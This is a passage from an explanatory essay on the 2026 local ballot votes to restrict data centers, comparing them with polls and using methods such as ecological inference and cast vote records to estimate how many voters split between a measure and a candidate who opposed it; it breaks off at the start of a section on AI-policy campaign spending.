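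Past errors make the final range wide. Hopkins examined 438 poll questions on state ballot measures from 2003 to 2010 and found an average error of 7.8 points in either direction. A pollster might report 59% as "51% to 67%", but many results would fall outside that range because 7.8 is only the average. If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 × 7.8, or 9.8 points. The 95% range would then be about 19 points either side of the poll, or 40% to 78%, with about an 18% chance that the measure fails. A careful survey that follows all five steps should do better than the average of those polls, but the pollster would need to test the method on past measures to know by how much.

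## What the 2026 data center votes measured

Support in the November 3, 2026 local votes on data centers mostly matched or exceeded support in the polls, although popular proposals often lose support between the survey and the ballot. Data centers house the computers that run AI models. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about them and favored new limits or requirements in 40, according to the National Law Review.

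Other trackers report different totals because they used different rules and dates. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports a Ballotpedia figure of at least 50 for the whole year. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026) excludes votes held before November from its main count, which the journalists Thornton and Ford put at 45 or more. Redbud added local reporting and county election records to Ballotpedia's list, so it probably included a few measures that Ballotpedia did not. Counts for Ohio also vary because Wilmington voted separately on four pieces of land. The state had 21 measures if each of those votes counts, or 18 if the town counts once. In all of these November counts, Harwood, North Dakota, was the only place where the restrictive side lost.

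Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a developer on December 1, approving bonds for a $6.6 billion data center by about 65% to 35%, with around 1,006 people voting, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Opponents had forced the vote by petition. But construction had already begun, and the vote was on financing and a 30-year tax reduction, so the result doesn't measure how many people would have wanted the data center at all.

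### Bans, pauses, power limits and public votes

The 40 restrictive results include very different decisions. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's count of 27 measures that limited data centers directly or expressed opposition to them. These included five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month pauses in Maine, and two advisory votes in Illinois. Other measures set zoning requirements or made large developments subject to a public vote.

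Ohio had enough measures to compare the types. The averages below use the unofficial results in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) and count each measure equally.

| Type of Ohio measure | Measures | Restrictive vote, range (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centers | 3 | 76–82 | 78 |
| Ban on data centers above a power limit | 8 | 61–80 | 71 |
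| Review or public vote for large developments in general | 3 | 53–60 | 56 |
| Conditions on data centers' tax incentives and noise | 1 | 87 | 87 |
| Proposal favoring data centers, so that "no" was the restrictive vote | 6 | 79–87 | About 81 |

Hubbard banned all data centers within the city, with 76% in favor. In Urbana, 77% approved a measure to "prohibit construction of data centers," the wording in K99.1FM's *ELECTION 2026* (2026). But Urbana's ban applies only to data centers with peak demand above 7.5 megawatts, so some voters may have thought they were approving a stricter rule. Early reports reversed the two cities' percentages.

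Most of the other limits were 25 megawatts. The National Law Review explains that limits around this size allow what the public thinks of as a normal data center while keeping out the giant ones built for AI and cloud computing. Critics doubt that the number has a clear technical basis.

Grove City's measure was much broader. A development there now needs a citywide vote if it covers 50 acres or more, draws over 20 megawatts, or has a daily water use above half a million gallons. Only 54.6% of voters backed the measure. Someone who wanted to keep out data centers might have voted against it to avoid a citywide vote on every large housing or warehouse project.

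Emporia, Kansas, adopted a ten-year pause on "high-impact" data centers, though the city is waiting for a court to decide whether the vote was legal. This appears to be the Kansas measure that The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes as covering facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Its definition is based on water use and Urbana's on electricity use, and neither depends on whether the computers run AI.

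### Why Harwood voted no

Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have changed how the city reviews large industrial projects. Before approving one, the city would have needed an independent technical review, a public hearing, and written findings backed by evidence. The rules would not have affected the $3 billion data center that Applied Digital was already building there. Several headlines nonetheless called the result a vote in favor of data centers.

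Residents had some reason to want a more open process. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they learned of the project about three weeks before construction began and that the mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer. Michael Swartz, a software developer, helped start a group that drafted the amendment and collected 91 signatures in three days, more than the 40 it needed.

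Swartz blames the ballot wording for part of the defeat. He told Thornton and Ford that, given the town's description of the measure, "even I would've voted no." In *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026), he says the rewritten summary made the proposal sound more burdensome.

Swartz is hardly neutral, but official wording can matter a great deal, as Mellman's 25-point range for drafts of Nevada's gun measure showed. Harwood's amendment received 24.4%, so even adding all 25 points would have left it at 49.4%, short of a majority. Harwood's voters had also been hearing about the dispute for a year, so most probably didn't rely on the summary alone. The wording may have made the defeat much worse, but it probably wasn't the only cause.

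The measure also faced organized opposition. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed it, calling its requirements too expensive for a small city and pointing out that they would apply to other businesses. Swartz said the regional chamber of commerce matched his group's mailers one for one. The chamber claimed the amendment would cost taxpayers an extra $300,000 to $544,000, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026).

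Elsewhere, restrictions passed despite opposition from local officials. In Piqua, Ohio, 67% voted for a 25-megawatt limit, and at least 70% voted to remove each of three commissioners after the city approved a data center for Meta. Urbana voters removed their mayor on the same day they approved the ban. But Harwood's mayor had a stronger financial argument, because the town expected so much money from a project already under construction.

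Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center* puts the expected property tax revenue at about $1.65 million a year, or six times what the town collected in 2024. That is roughly $1,800 per resident. Councilman Chris Higgins warned that the amendment could lead Applied Digital to remove its site from the city limits, and Harwood would then lose the money. So people could have feared losing the existing project's taxes even though the new rules would not have applied to it.

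Tax revenue is probably the best single explanation, but voters heard about it from the same officials and business groups campaigning against the measure, so the result can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the people talking about it. A randomized survey could have separated the two by giving some residents the tax estimate without a source and others the same estimate attributed to the mayor. It could also have varied whether residents saw Swartz's description or the town's.

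The amendment's broad scope probably hurt it too. Ohio's three measures on large developments in general averaged 56%, well below the bans aimed at data centers. Harwood's result is less unusual compared with those measures than with Hubbard's ban. But a general rule can do better. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reported that in April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed requiring public approval of tax districts over $10 million that help finance development.

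### How the votes compare with the polls

Polls had already found strong opposition to data centers, though the percentages varied:

| Poll in 2026 | Question | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Northern University, Ohio adults | Oppose data center construction in their communities | 55 |
| The same poll | Support legal restrictions and power caps on very large data centers | 57 |
| Bowling Green State University, Ohioans | Favor a temporary ban on new construction | 71 |
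| Quinnipiac, American voters | Would oppose a new data center in their community | 72 |
| Heatmap, American public | Oppose data center development in their communities | 75 |

The Ohio Northern figures come from FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), and the Bowling Green figure comes from Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Thornton and Ford cite the Quinnipiac poll, and The New Republic cites the Heatmap poll.

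All eleven Ohio bans, full and partial, received more support than the 57% in the Ohio Northern poll. Their average was 73%, 16 points higher. Support didn't necessarily grow by that much, because the 57% is probably a share of all respondents, including those who were unsure. If 20% of respondents were unsure, for example, support among the rest would be 71%, only 2 points below the bans' average.

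The two Ohio polls were taken in the same month but differed by 14 points. Part of the gap could be because one asked about permanent restrictions and the other about a temporary ban, which is easier to accept for someone who just wants more time. The votes were much closer to the higher poll, but that doesn't show that poll was more accurate, since none of the eleven bans was temporary and the towns that voted were not a random sample of Ohio.

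A Wisconsin poll result was also close to the vote in Port Washington, where 66% backed the city's measure. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* reports that 69% of the state's voters thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. The two questions were quite different, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Why support didn't collapse at the ballot

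One possible reason is that a ban on data centers keeps a town as it is. Status quo bias might lead cautious people to vote against a ban because it changes the law, or for it because it prevents a change to the land nearby.

Ohio provides a rough test of whether voters were reluctant to change the law. If they were, restrictions should have done worse when they needed a yes vote than when they needed a no vote. They did, by about 8 points. The bans averaged 73% support, while proposals that favored data centers lost with about 81% opposed. But those proposals mostly involved particular sites or developers, which may have angered people more than the general idea of a data center. A habit of voting no can't explain the bans' success, because they needed a yes vote and still won easily.

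The results fit better with residents wanting to preserve their town as it is. In both Harwood and Clarksville, construction had started before the vote, so voting against the developer could no longer keep things as they were. But these are only two towns, and both expected economic benefits. Clarksville's developer had also given $150,000 to the local school district, and Debra Hobbs, who helped put the bonds to a vote, thought the developer's spending had won people over.

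Another explanation is that measures reached the ballot mainly in places where opposition was already strong. More than half began as citizen initiatives, according to Capital B. Many towns also faced a particular project, such as the data center proposed near a school and nursing homes in Urbana.

The Ohio results support this explanation in two ways. Seven towns voted on bans with the same 25-megawatt limit, and support ranged from 61% in Oregon to 80% in Trenton. Because the rules differed so little, most of that 19-point spread must come from differences between the towns and their campaigns. Full bans also got more support on average than these limited ones. Within a single town, a limited ban should get at least as much support as a full one, because people who want to keep out every data center should also be willing to keep out the largest. Full bans probably did better because the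 most strongly opposed towns chose them, although three full bans are too few to be sure.

This kind of selection makes it hard to tell whether support fell during the campaigns. If 87% of Urbana's voters had supported the ban in the summer, the 77% in November would be a 10-point drop, even though it was 20 points above support for restrictions in the Ohio Northern poll. Nevada's background check vote was different because the poll estimate and the result covered the same state. To measure the change in Urbana, a pollster would have needed to ask Urbana's voters about the actual measure before the campaign.

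Selection doesn't fully explain the results, though. A measure can get onto the ballot without majority support. In Harwood, nearly as many people signed the petition (91) as voted for the amendment (105). National opposition of 72% to 75% also suggests that restrictions would have passed in many towns that didn't vote on them, but by smaller margins. A better test may come in 2027 if Conserve Ohio, a group that wants to ban data centers above 25 megawatts, gets its proposed constitutional amendment onto the statewide ballot. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* notes that nine communities based their measures on that proposal, so voters across Ohio would be deciding on almost the same rule.

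Opponents of the bans may also have campaigned less effectively than opponents of other ballot measures. When Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June, there was no formal opposition and the developer had withdrawn, Governing reported. In November, by contrast, the campaign group Data Center Resistance said technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That figure comes from one side of the dispute, but if it is even roughly right, many measures passed despite the kind of heavily funded opposition that may have reduced support for Washington State's carbon taxes by 20 points.

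The lack of a clear party divide probably helped the measures hold their support. In the Wisconsin poll, 62% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, whereas Nevada's gun vote closely followed the presidential vote. A Republican could vote to restrict data centers without feeling that the Democrats had won, even though Trump had urged communities to build them.

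### Power, water and land, but not AI safety rules

None of Ohio's 21 measures set rules for AI models, such as requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities, obtain licenses, or report accidents. A town can ban data centers while its residents keep using AI that runs elsewhere, and a safety-testing law could pass without stopping any planned data center.

People's reasons for voting were often local as well. WVXU's environment reporter, Isabel Nissley, said rising electricity bills were a major concern, along with noise, pollution, water use and a lack of openness from officials. Holzman's *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers* reports that Emporia voters also approved a pause on large battery storage systems, in a question next to the one on data centers. Opposition to AI can't explain the vote on batteries.

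People can view data centers more or less favorably than they view AI. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she didn't oppose AI in general. Mark Kerkvliet, a longtime Harwood resident, supported his town's data center after the local power cooperative assured him it wouldn't raise bills. He said he was thinking of the good of the town and didn't particularly like data centers or AI.

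The AI Policy Institute asked about both subjects in its 2026 polling. The answers to its two questions about a local ban showed that some people who would vote for a ban might accept a data center with mandatory safeguards, a choice that voters in Urbana and Hubbard didn't have.

In the institute's figures, 57% prefer a ban to a data center with no AI-specific rules, and 71% support mandatory safety tests. If both figures describe the same electorate, anywhere from 28% to 57% of voters could support both policies. The minimum is 57 + 71 − 100, and the maximum assumes that everyone who wants the ban also wants the tests. Pollsters can find the actual overlap by asking each person about both policies and reporting how many gave each combination of answers.

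In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Because the poll combined the two subjects, someone worried about an electric bill and someone worried about losing control of advanced AI could both have given that answer.

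## Estimating how many voters split between a measure and a candidate

According to FOX 2 Detroit, Ohio towns voted by large margins to restrict data centers on the same day that 45.1% of the state's voters backed Republican Senator Jon Husted, whom his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, had called "the face of data centers." If many of Husted's voters also backed the restrictions, support reached well beyond the party that campaigned on the issue. But election offices usually publish a separate total for each contest, so analysts have to estimate how many people voted for both Husted and the restrictions.

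*Ticket-splitting* means voting for candidates of different parties on one ballot. A *measure-candidate split* means voting for a ballot measure and, on the same ballot, for a candidate who opposes that policy or whose party does. Ticket-splitting is weak evidence of views on policy, because someone who votes for a Republican president and a Democratic House member may just know the House member's name or dislike the challenger. A measure has no name recognition or personality, and a voter who backs it alongside a candidate from the opposing side has supported the policy without supporting the party behind it. This split is therefore more direct evidence that support for the policy crosses party lines.

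### What the totals prove

Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, and all of them vote in a two-candidate race and on a data center ban. The Republican, who opposes the ban, gets 600 votes, and the other candidate, who supports it, gets 400. The ban gets 760 votes.

The ban ran 16 points ahead of the Republican, which shows only that at least 160 people voted for the ban but not for the Republican. Those people didn't split, so the gap doesn't mean that 16% of voters did.

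To find the smallest possible split, start with the 240 people who voted against the ban. Even if every one of them was a Republican voter, the Republican's other 360 voters must have backed it. The largest possible split is all 600. With R for the Republican's votes, M for the measure's and N for the number of voters, the limits are:

Fewest who chose both = R + M − N (or zero, if that is negative)

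Most who chose both = the smaller of R and M

So between 60% and 100% of the Republican's voters backed the ban. In a two-candidate race, a shortcut is to subtract the votes for the candidate who *supports* the measure from the votes for the measure. Here, 760 minus 400 is also 360.

These limits are correct if the counts are, because they involve no assumptions about how people behave. But they are often too wide to compare the two candidates' voters. Support for the ban among the other candidate's 400 voters could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, so the totals can't show which group liked it more.

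Doing the same sum in each precinct sometimes narrows the range:

| Precinct | Voters | Republican votes | Votes for the ban | Republican voters who backed the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 120 (40%) | 240 (80%) | 60 to 120 |
| B | 400 | 240 (60%) | 304 (76%) | 144 to 240 |
| C | 300 | 240 (80%) | 216 (72%) | 156 to 216 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 760 (76%) | 360 to 576 |

In precinct C, the Republican got 24 more votes than the ban, so at least 24 of his voters didn't back it. That lowers the maximum share of his voters across the town who could have backed the ban from 100% to 96%.

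### Goodman's regression

Across the precincts, support for the ban falls by 4 points for every 20-point rise in the Republican's vote share. *Goodman's regression*, named after the statistician Leo Goodman, extends that trend to an imaginary precinct where everyone voted for the Republican and another where nobody did.

It relies on a piece of bookkeeping that is true in any precinct:

Ban share = p × r + (1 − p) × o

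Here p is the Republican's share of the precinct, r is support for the ban among his voters, and o is support among everyone else. The line that fits the three precincts is

Ban share = 88 − 0.2 × Republican share

with both shares in percent. In a precinct with no Republican voters it gives 88%, and in one with only Republican voters it gives 68%. The method therefore estimates that 68% of the Republican's voters backed the ban, or 408 people, along with 88% of the others, or 352. Together they make up the 760.

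The calculation treats r and o as the same in every precinct. They can vary somewhat, as long as the variation is unrelated to how Republican the precinct is. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, note that Goodman himself warned against taking this for granted.

People with similar politics often vote differently in different places. *Republicans Skeptical, Democrats Divided on Election Reform* (Vanderklipp, 2025) compares two counties that each gave Trump about 32% of the vote in 2024. Election reform measures got 60% in Blaine County, Idaho, and 49% in Washington County, Oregon. The measures differed, which may explain part of the gap. Vanderklipp suggests that Democrats had more to gain from new election rules in Idaho, where they are usually out of power.

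In the invented town, all three of these patterns fit the precinct results exactly:

| How people might have voted | Support among the Republican's voters (%) | Support among other voters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate's voters behave the same way in every precinct | 68 | 88 |
| Neighbors vote alike on the ban, whichever candidate they chose | 75 | 77 |
| Support is highest in precinct A, near the proposed site, and Republican voters are keener than their neighbors everywhere | 88 | 58 |

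In the last row, 100% of the Republican's voters in precinct A back the ban, as do 90% in B and 80% in C, compared with 67%, 55% and 40% of other voters. The Republican's voters are more likely than other voters to support the ban in every precinct, but the regression gives the opposite result because precinct A is both nearest to the site and the least Republican.

The *ecological fallacy* is drawing a false conclusion about individuals from a pattern among places. Kuriwaki and McCartan give an example from 1968, when the segregationist George Wallace ran for president. In North Carolina, Wallace did better in counties where more of the population was Black. The pattern came from white voters, who supported him at higher rates in those counties. In a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of the Black respondents who had voted reported choosing him.

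### What King's method adds

Gary King's *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997) combined the regression with the limits for each precinct. In precinct A, if half of the Republican's voters backed the ban, all of the other voters must have. If all of the Republican's voters backed it, 67% of the others did. The possible pairs of percentages lie on a straight line between these two extremes, and each precinct has its own line.

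King's method assumes that the precincts' true combinations cluster around a common center, following a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. It estimates that distribution from all the precincts together, then uses it to find a likely point on each precinct's line. It never produces impossible results, as Goodman's method can, and it gives each precinct its own estimate. A real application needs far more than three precincts.

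However, the basic version of King's method still assumes that how a candidate's supporters vote is unrelated to how many of them live in the precinct. If the last row of the table were true, its estimate could therefore be wrong in the same direction as the regression's. Kuriwaki and McCartan demonstrate the problem with 20 simulated precincts. When the assumption held, the true figure was 50.8%, and the regression gave 50.9% and King's method 51.1%. Adding a single unusual precinct made the regression wrong by more than 40 points, and King's method was not much more accurate.

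Analysts can reduce the error by accounting for other differences between precincts, such as income or distance from the proposed site. This works only if they measure the differences that matter and those differences don't track party too closely. In the invented town, distance from the site rises in step with the Republican vote, so no calculation could separate their effects.

Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested the methods on real ballots from 63 congressional districts in 2020, which showed how each anonymous person had voted. In part of Wisconsin's 8th district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters also chose the Republican congressman Mike Gallagher. The regression estimated that 9% of Biden's voters and 102% of Trump's voters had chosen Gallagher.

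King's method and most of the others also tended to underestimate ticket-splitting, often by 2 or 3 percentage points. That is a large error when only 5.2% of Biden and Trump voters crossed over in the House race. The estimates were low because people split their tickets least in the most one-sided precincts, which have the most influence on the fitted line.

If votes on a data center ban followed the same pattern, the true figure for the town's Republican voters would be higher than 68%. But a ban isn't a party's candidate, and opinion of it could depend more on where people live than on how one-sided their precinct is. An analyst should report the 68% together with the range of 60% to 96%, which holds whether or not votes on the ban followed that pattern.

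### Reading the split from individual ballots

A *cast vote record* is the anonymous electronic record of every choice on one ballot. Counting the ballots that have both a vote for the Republican and a vote for the ban gives the split directly:

| Invented cast vote records | For the ban | Against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the Republican | 430 | 170 | 600 |
| Voted for the other candidate | 330 | 70 | 400 |
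| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Here 72% of the Republican's voters backed the ban, and nobody had to assume anything about precincts.

The records list the voter's choice in each contest, including blanks and contests where the voter marked too many options, and often the precinct, but no names. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (2023) distinguishes them from ballot images, which are scans of paper ballots. An image also captures stray marks and handwriting, so it is more likely to reveal who cast the ballot.

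Access to cast vote records depends heavily on where the voter lives. *Cast vote records* (Kuriwaki, Reece and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of 42.7 million voters in 20 states, built from files that citizens obtained through public records requests after the 2020 election. Officials in 23 states responded that they had no such records to provide under their open records laws. North Carolina, South Carolina and New York are among the states that shield these records from requests. Even in Ohio, where many counties released files, the database covers only 32% of the presidential vote.

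The database also leaves out ballot measures, because its creators lacked standardized official results to check them against. Someone studying a measure has to use the counties' original files. If a ballot is long, the scanner may store each sheet separately, with the candidates on one and the measure on another. Kuriwaki and colleagues could not reconnect the sheets in about ten counties, including Los Angeles, so researchers can't use those files to count voters who split between contests on different sheets.

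Anonymous records can still expose someone's vote. If only three people in a precinct received one version of the ballot, and all three chose the same candidate, anyone with the public list of who voted could work out their choices. Kuriwaki and colleagues found that this was theoretically possible for at most 5,391 of about 166.7 million choices, and they merged small precincts to prevent it. Ordinary precinct totals already reveal nearly all the same information. The risk deserves more attention in a small town, where a measure may apply to only part of a precinct.

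### What the ballot studies have found

Ballot records confirm that committed partisans rarely switch sides between candidates. In the parts of five battleground states that the database covers, 1.9% of people who voted for Republicans in every other contest studied chose Biden in 2020, and 1.2% of equally loyal Democrats chose Trump.

In *How Partisan Are U.S. Local Elections?*, Conevska, Hirano and colleagues (2025) studied the ballots of more than 50 million people. Within a typical contest, voters' national party loyalties explained more than 80% of the variation in votes for partisan state and local offices, but less than 10% for local ballot measures.

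This gives a baseline for the data center votes. Because party usually explains little about votes on local measures, a large split between a town's data center ban and candidates would be normal rather than a sign that AI policy has special appeal across parties. A state or national AI law could divide voters more by party, since the parties campaign much harder over those laws.

Support for a ballot measure can divide sharply by party. In 2024 Alaskans voted on whether to repeal their system of open primaries and ranked choice voting, in which people rank candidates in order of preference. Vanderklipp used the state's cast vote records to find that 83% of Kamala Harris's voters wanted to keep the system, compared with 19% of Trump's. Much of the state's Republican establishment had opposed the system, and Vanderklipp thinks that this and negative advertising probably caused the divide.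 The ballots alone can't confirm that, because Republican voters could have been following their party or could have disliked the system anyway.

Two older studies used individual ballots from Los Angeles County to study more than one measure at a time. Jeffrey Lewis's *Estimating Voter Preference Distributions from Individual-Level Voting Data* (2001) developed a way to estimate the distribution of opinion within a group of voters from their choices on many questions. *Beyond the Median* (2004), by Elisabeth Gerber and Lewis, compared voters' preferences with their legislators' behavior. It found that the typical voter's preferences constrained legislators more in districts where people thought alike than in divided districts.

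This approach would help measure support for AI policy if a ballot had several related questions. A person who votes for a data center ban, a pause on battery storage and a limit on large warehouses probably cares about land use. A researcher who saw only the vote for the data center ban couldn't tell that person from someone worried about AI.

### People who leave the measure blank

All the calculations for the invented town assumed that everyone answered both questions. In practice, some people leave the measure blank (roll-off), and ignoring them can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

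If 100 of the 1,000 voters skip the ban and 76% of the remaining 900 support it, the ban has 684 votes rather than 760. At least 284 people (600 + 684 − 1,000) must then have voted for both the Republican and the ban, which is only 47% of the Republican's voters. An analyst who combined the published percentages, 60% and 76%, would wrongly conclude that at least 60% of the Republican's voters, a majority, must have backed the ban.

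The answer also depends on whether people who skipped the question count. If all 100 of them voted for the Republican, at least 284 of his 500 voters who answered backed the ban, or 57%. If none of them did, at least 384 of his 600 voters backed it, or 64%. So in either case a majority of his voters who answered must have backed the ban, though a majority of all his voters may not have.

For comparison, 3.9% of Biden's and Trump's voters in the districts Kuriwaki and McCartan studied skipped the House race or chose a minor party. It is safest to use counts rather than percentages and to take N from the number of ballots cast. Cast vote records solve the problem completely because they show which contests each voter left blank.

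### When the candidate agrees with the measure

Someone who votes for a measure and for a candidate who supports it hasn't split their vote. Brown focused his Senate campaign on opposing data centers, according to Engadget, so a person who voted for him and for a local ban was being consistent. This holds even for a lifelong Republican, though such a voter may well have split the ticket elsewhere on the ballot.

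The race for governor of Ohio has the same problem. Hafeez reports in *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers* that the winner, Democrat Amy Acton, supported a statewide pause on data centers until lawmakers could add safeguards. A pause isn't a permanent ban, but a vote for both Acton and a ban is hardly evidence that support for the ban crosses party lines.

Husted's voters are the more informative group, but the evidence that voting for both Husted and a ban is a split is mostly indirect. Brown's advertisements blamed Husted for the number of data centers in Ohio, and Trump, who endorsed Husted, had urged communities to accept data centers. An analyst should check what the candidate had said about local bans, since a politician can welcome data centers and still think that towns should decide.

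How to interpret a split vote also depends on what the voter believed about the candidate. If someone voted for Husted and a ban without ever having heard his views on data centers, their votes show that the ban appealed to a Republican's supporter, but not that they weighed the two positions and accepted the disagreement.

### Abortion and the minimum wage in 2024

The 2024 election provides much larger examples. Voters in several states that Trump won also approved abortion protections or higher minimum wages, policies that Democrats more often support. The table applies the formula to statewide results, on the assumption that the same people voted in both contests.

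| Measure, 2024 | Yes (%) | Trump (%) | Smallest possible share of Trump's voters who voted yes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, abortion | 61.6 | 52.2 | 26 |
| Florida, abortion | 57.2 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Missouri, abortion | 51.6 | 58.5 | 17 |
| Missouri, minimum wage and paid sick leave | 57.6 | 58.5 | 27 |
| Alaska, minimum wage and paid sick leave | 58.0 | 54.5 | 23 |

Florida shows why the raw gap is such a poor guide. The measure and Trump finished about a point apart, yet nearly a quarter of his voters, at the very least, must have supported it. (It still failed, because Florida requires 60%.)

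Bloomberg's *More Than 2 Million Americans Backed Trump and Abortion Access* (2024) put the total at 2.6 million or more across the ten states with abortion measures, or at least one in seven of Trump's voters there. Figures like these are minimums, and the true number could be much higher. Using county results instead of statewide ones can raise the minimum but never lower it, for the same reason that precinct results can narrow the range in the invented town.

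Exit pollsters ask people directly how they voted, so their data can give an estimate instead of a range. CBS News' *Abortion rights support didn't always translate into Harris support* reports that about a quarter of those who voted for the Arizona and Nevada measures also backed Trump. The share of Trump's voters who backed the measure was higher in Arizona, where a quarter of the 61.6% who voted yes is about 15% of all voters, or roughly 30% of Trump's.

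The Arizona total can be used to check the exit poll. If only 30% of Trump's voters backed the measure, about 96% of all other voters must have backed it for the total to reach 61.6%. That seems a little high even for Harris's supporters, so the true share among Trump's voters was probably somewhat above 30%. Rounding in the poll could easily explain the difference.

These voters did not necessarily reject Trump's position on abortion. He had said that states should decide, and voting on a state measure fits that position well. CBS's polling before the election found that voters were more inclined to believe him on this than to believe Harris's warning of a national ban. These votes still count as splits under the definition used here, because Trump's party opposed the policy, but they are weaker evidence of disagreement with Trump himself.

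Many voters who backed both Trump and an abortion measure also cared more about another issue. In the exit poll, their top issue was the economy. PRRI's *Making Sense of 2024's Abortion Ballot Initiatives* cites a 2023 survey in which 36% of Americans said they would vote only for a candidate who shared their view on abortion. The rest could support the measure and a candidate on the other side without contradicting themselves. Someone with a firm view on AI safety could likewise care more about another issue and vote for a candidate who opposes that view.

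In Missouri, the minimum wage measure got 6 points more than the abortion rights measure, so it probably drew more of Trump's voters. The vote totals can't prove this, because they allow for anywhere from 17% to 88% of Trump's voters backing the abortion measure and from 27% to 98% backing the minimum wage measure. In Alaska, where individual ballots are available, Vanderklipp found that significantly more of Trump's voters supported the higher minimum wage than supported keeping ranked choice voting.

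Party still mattered to these votes. About three quarters of those who backed the Arizona and Nevada measures did not vote for Trump, and Alaskans divided sharply by party over ranked choice voting. Daigon's claim in The Progressive that support for ballot issues in 2024 "didn't correlate" with support for candidates therefore goes too far. A policy can win in a state that its party loses even if the party's own voters supply most of the support.

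County patterns can mislead in the other direction. The 19th (2024) reported that Nevada counties where a majority backed the state's abortion measure had moved further toward Trump since 2020 than the other counties. Inferring that the people who voted for abortion rights moved toward him would be an ecological fallacy, because other people in the same counties could account for the whole shift.

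Votes on some measures follow party so closely that few voters split between the measure and their party's candidate. Robinson told Grossmann that the vote on Maine's gun measure tracked the presidential vote even more closely than the vote for Congress did. An AI safety measure could also divide voters by party if it became a test of party loyalty, even if it started with support from both sides.

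### How many of Husted's voters backed a ban?

The same method works for the Ohio towns. In Pataskala, 5,418 people voted for a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts and 1,941 voted against it, according to the preliminary county results that Hafeez gives. If everyone who voted in the Senate race also voted on the ban, at most 1,941 of Husted's voters opposed it and the rest supported it.

WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) reports that Trenton approved a ban with the same limit by 80% to 20% in unofficial results. The table gives the smallest possible share of Husted's voters who backed the ban in each town, depending on his share of the vote there. He got 45.1% statewide, and the county boards' precinct results would show his share in each town.

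| Husted's share of the town's vote | Pataskala: smallest share of his voters for the ban (%) | Trenton: smallest share of his voters for the ban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34 | 50 |
| 45.1% (his statewide share) | 42 | 56 |
| 55% | 52 | 64 |
| 65% | 59 | 69 |

The better Husted did, the stronger the evidence, because the same number of "no" votes would account for a smaller share of his voters. For the totals to prove that most of his voters backed the ban, he would have needed more than about 53% of the vote in Pataskala but only 40% in Trenton. Trenton is in Butler County, which Trump won easily in 2024, so Husted very probably got more than 40% there.

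Allowing for roll-off weakens the result in Trenton but does not overturn it. If 5% of voters left the question blank, Husted would have needed about 48% of the town's vote instead of 40%. These figures assume the least favorable case, in which every "no" vote and every blank came from Husted's supporters. Some of Brown's supporters surely voted no too, so the true share of Husted's voters who backed the ban was higher than the minimum.

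Trenton's Republicans also had reasons to vote against the ban. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce helped fund the campaign against it, and the city had said that building the data centers would let it go a year without its general fund property tax. If most of Husted's voters in Trenton supported the ban anyway, neither the business group's opposition nor the tax cut persuaded them. But Trenton had two large projects nearby, so we can't generalize from its result to Husted's voters across Ohio.

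Cast vote records could provide an exact figure in place of the table. Kuriwaki and colleagues' database includes 2020 records for Butler County and Champaign County, which includes Urbana. In both counties, the researchers had to rejoin the separate sheets of each ballot using record order and ballot version. Anyone who obtained the 2026 files would need to check that step carefully, since joining the wrong sheets would combine different people's votes.

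Piqua voted on both a data center limit and the removal of three commissioners who had opposed it. The limit got about 67%, and each removal, which followed the city's approval of Meta's project, got at least 70%. If everyone answered all the questions, at least 37% of voters supported both the limit and the removal of any given commissioner, and at least 3% voted to remove that commissioner without supporting the limit.

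That small group may have been angrier about how the city made the decision than about the data center. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that the commission used an emergency vote to avoid reading the proposal at three meetings. Paul Simmons, a commissioner who had voted against the project, said residents who spoke up "had been ignored, made fun of, treated horribly." However, roll-off alone could produce a 3-point difference if some people voted on the commissioners but skipped the limit.

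## What candidates' wins and losses say about AI policy

Democrats won back both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation claimed the results as a success. Brad Carson of Public First, the campaign group that wants stricter rules, called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules in place of state ones, could point to a much better record. NDTV Profit gives the figures for both:

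| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called |

These win rates mostly reflect which races each group chose. Taken as a measure of public opinion, they would mean that voters prefer light regulation, which almost every poll on the subject contradicts.

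### How a group can win 85% of its races

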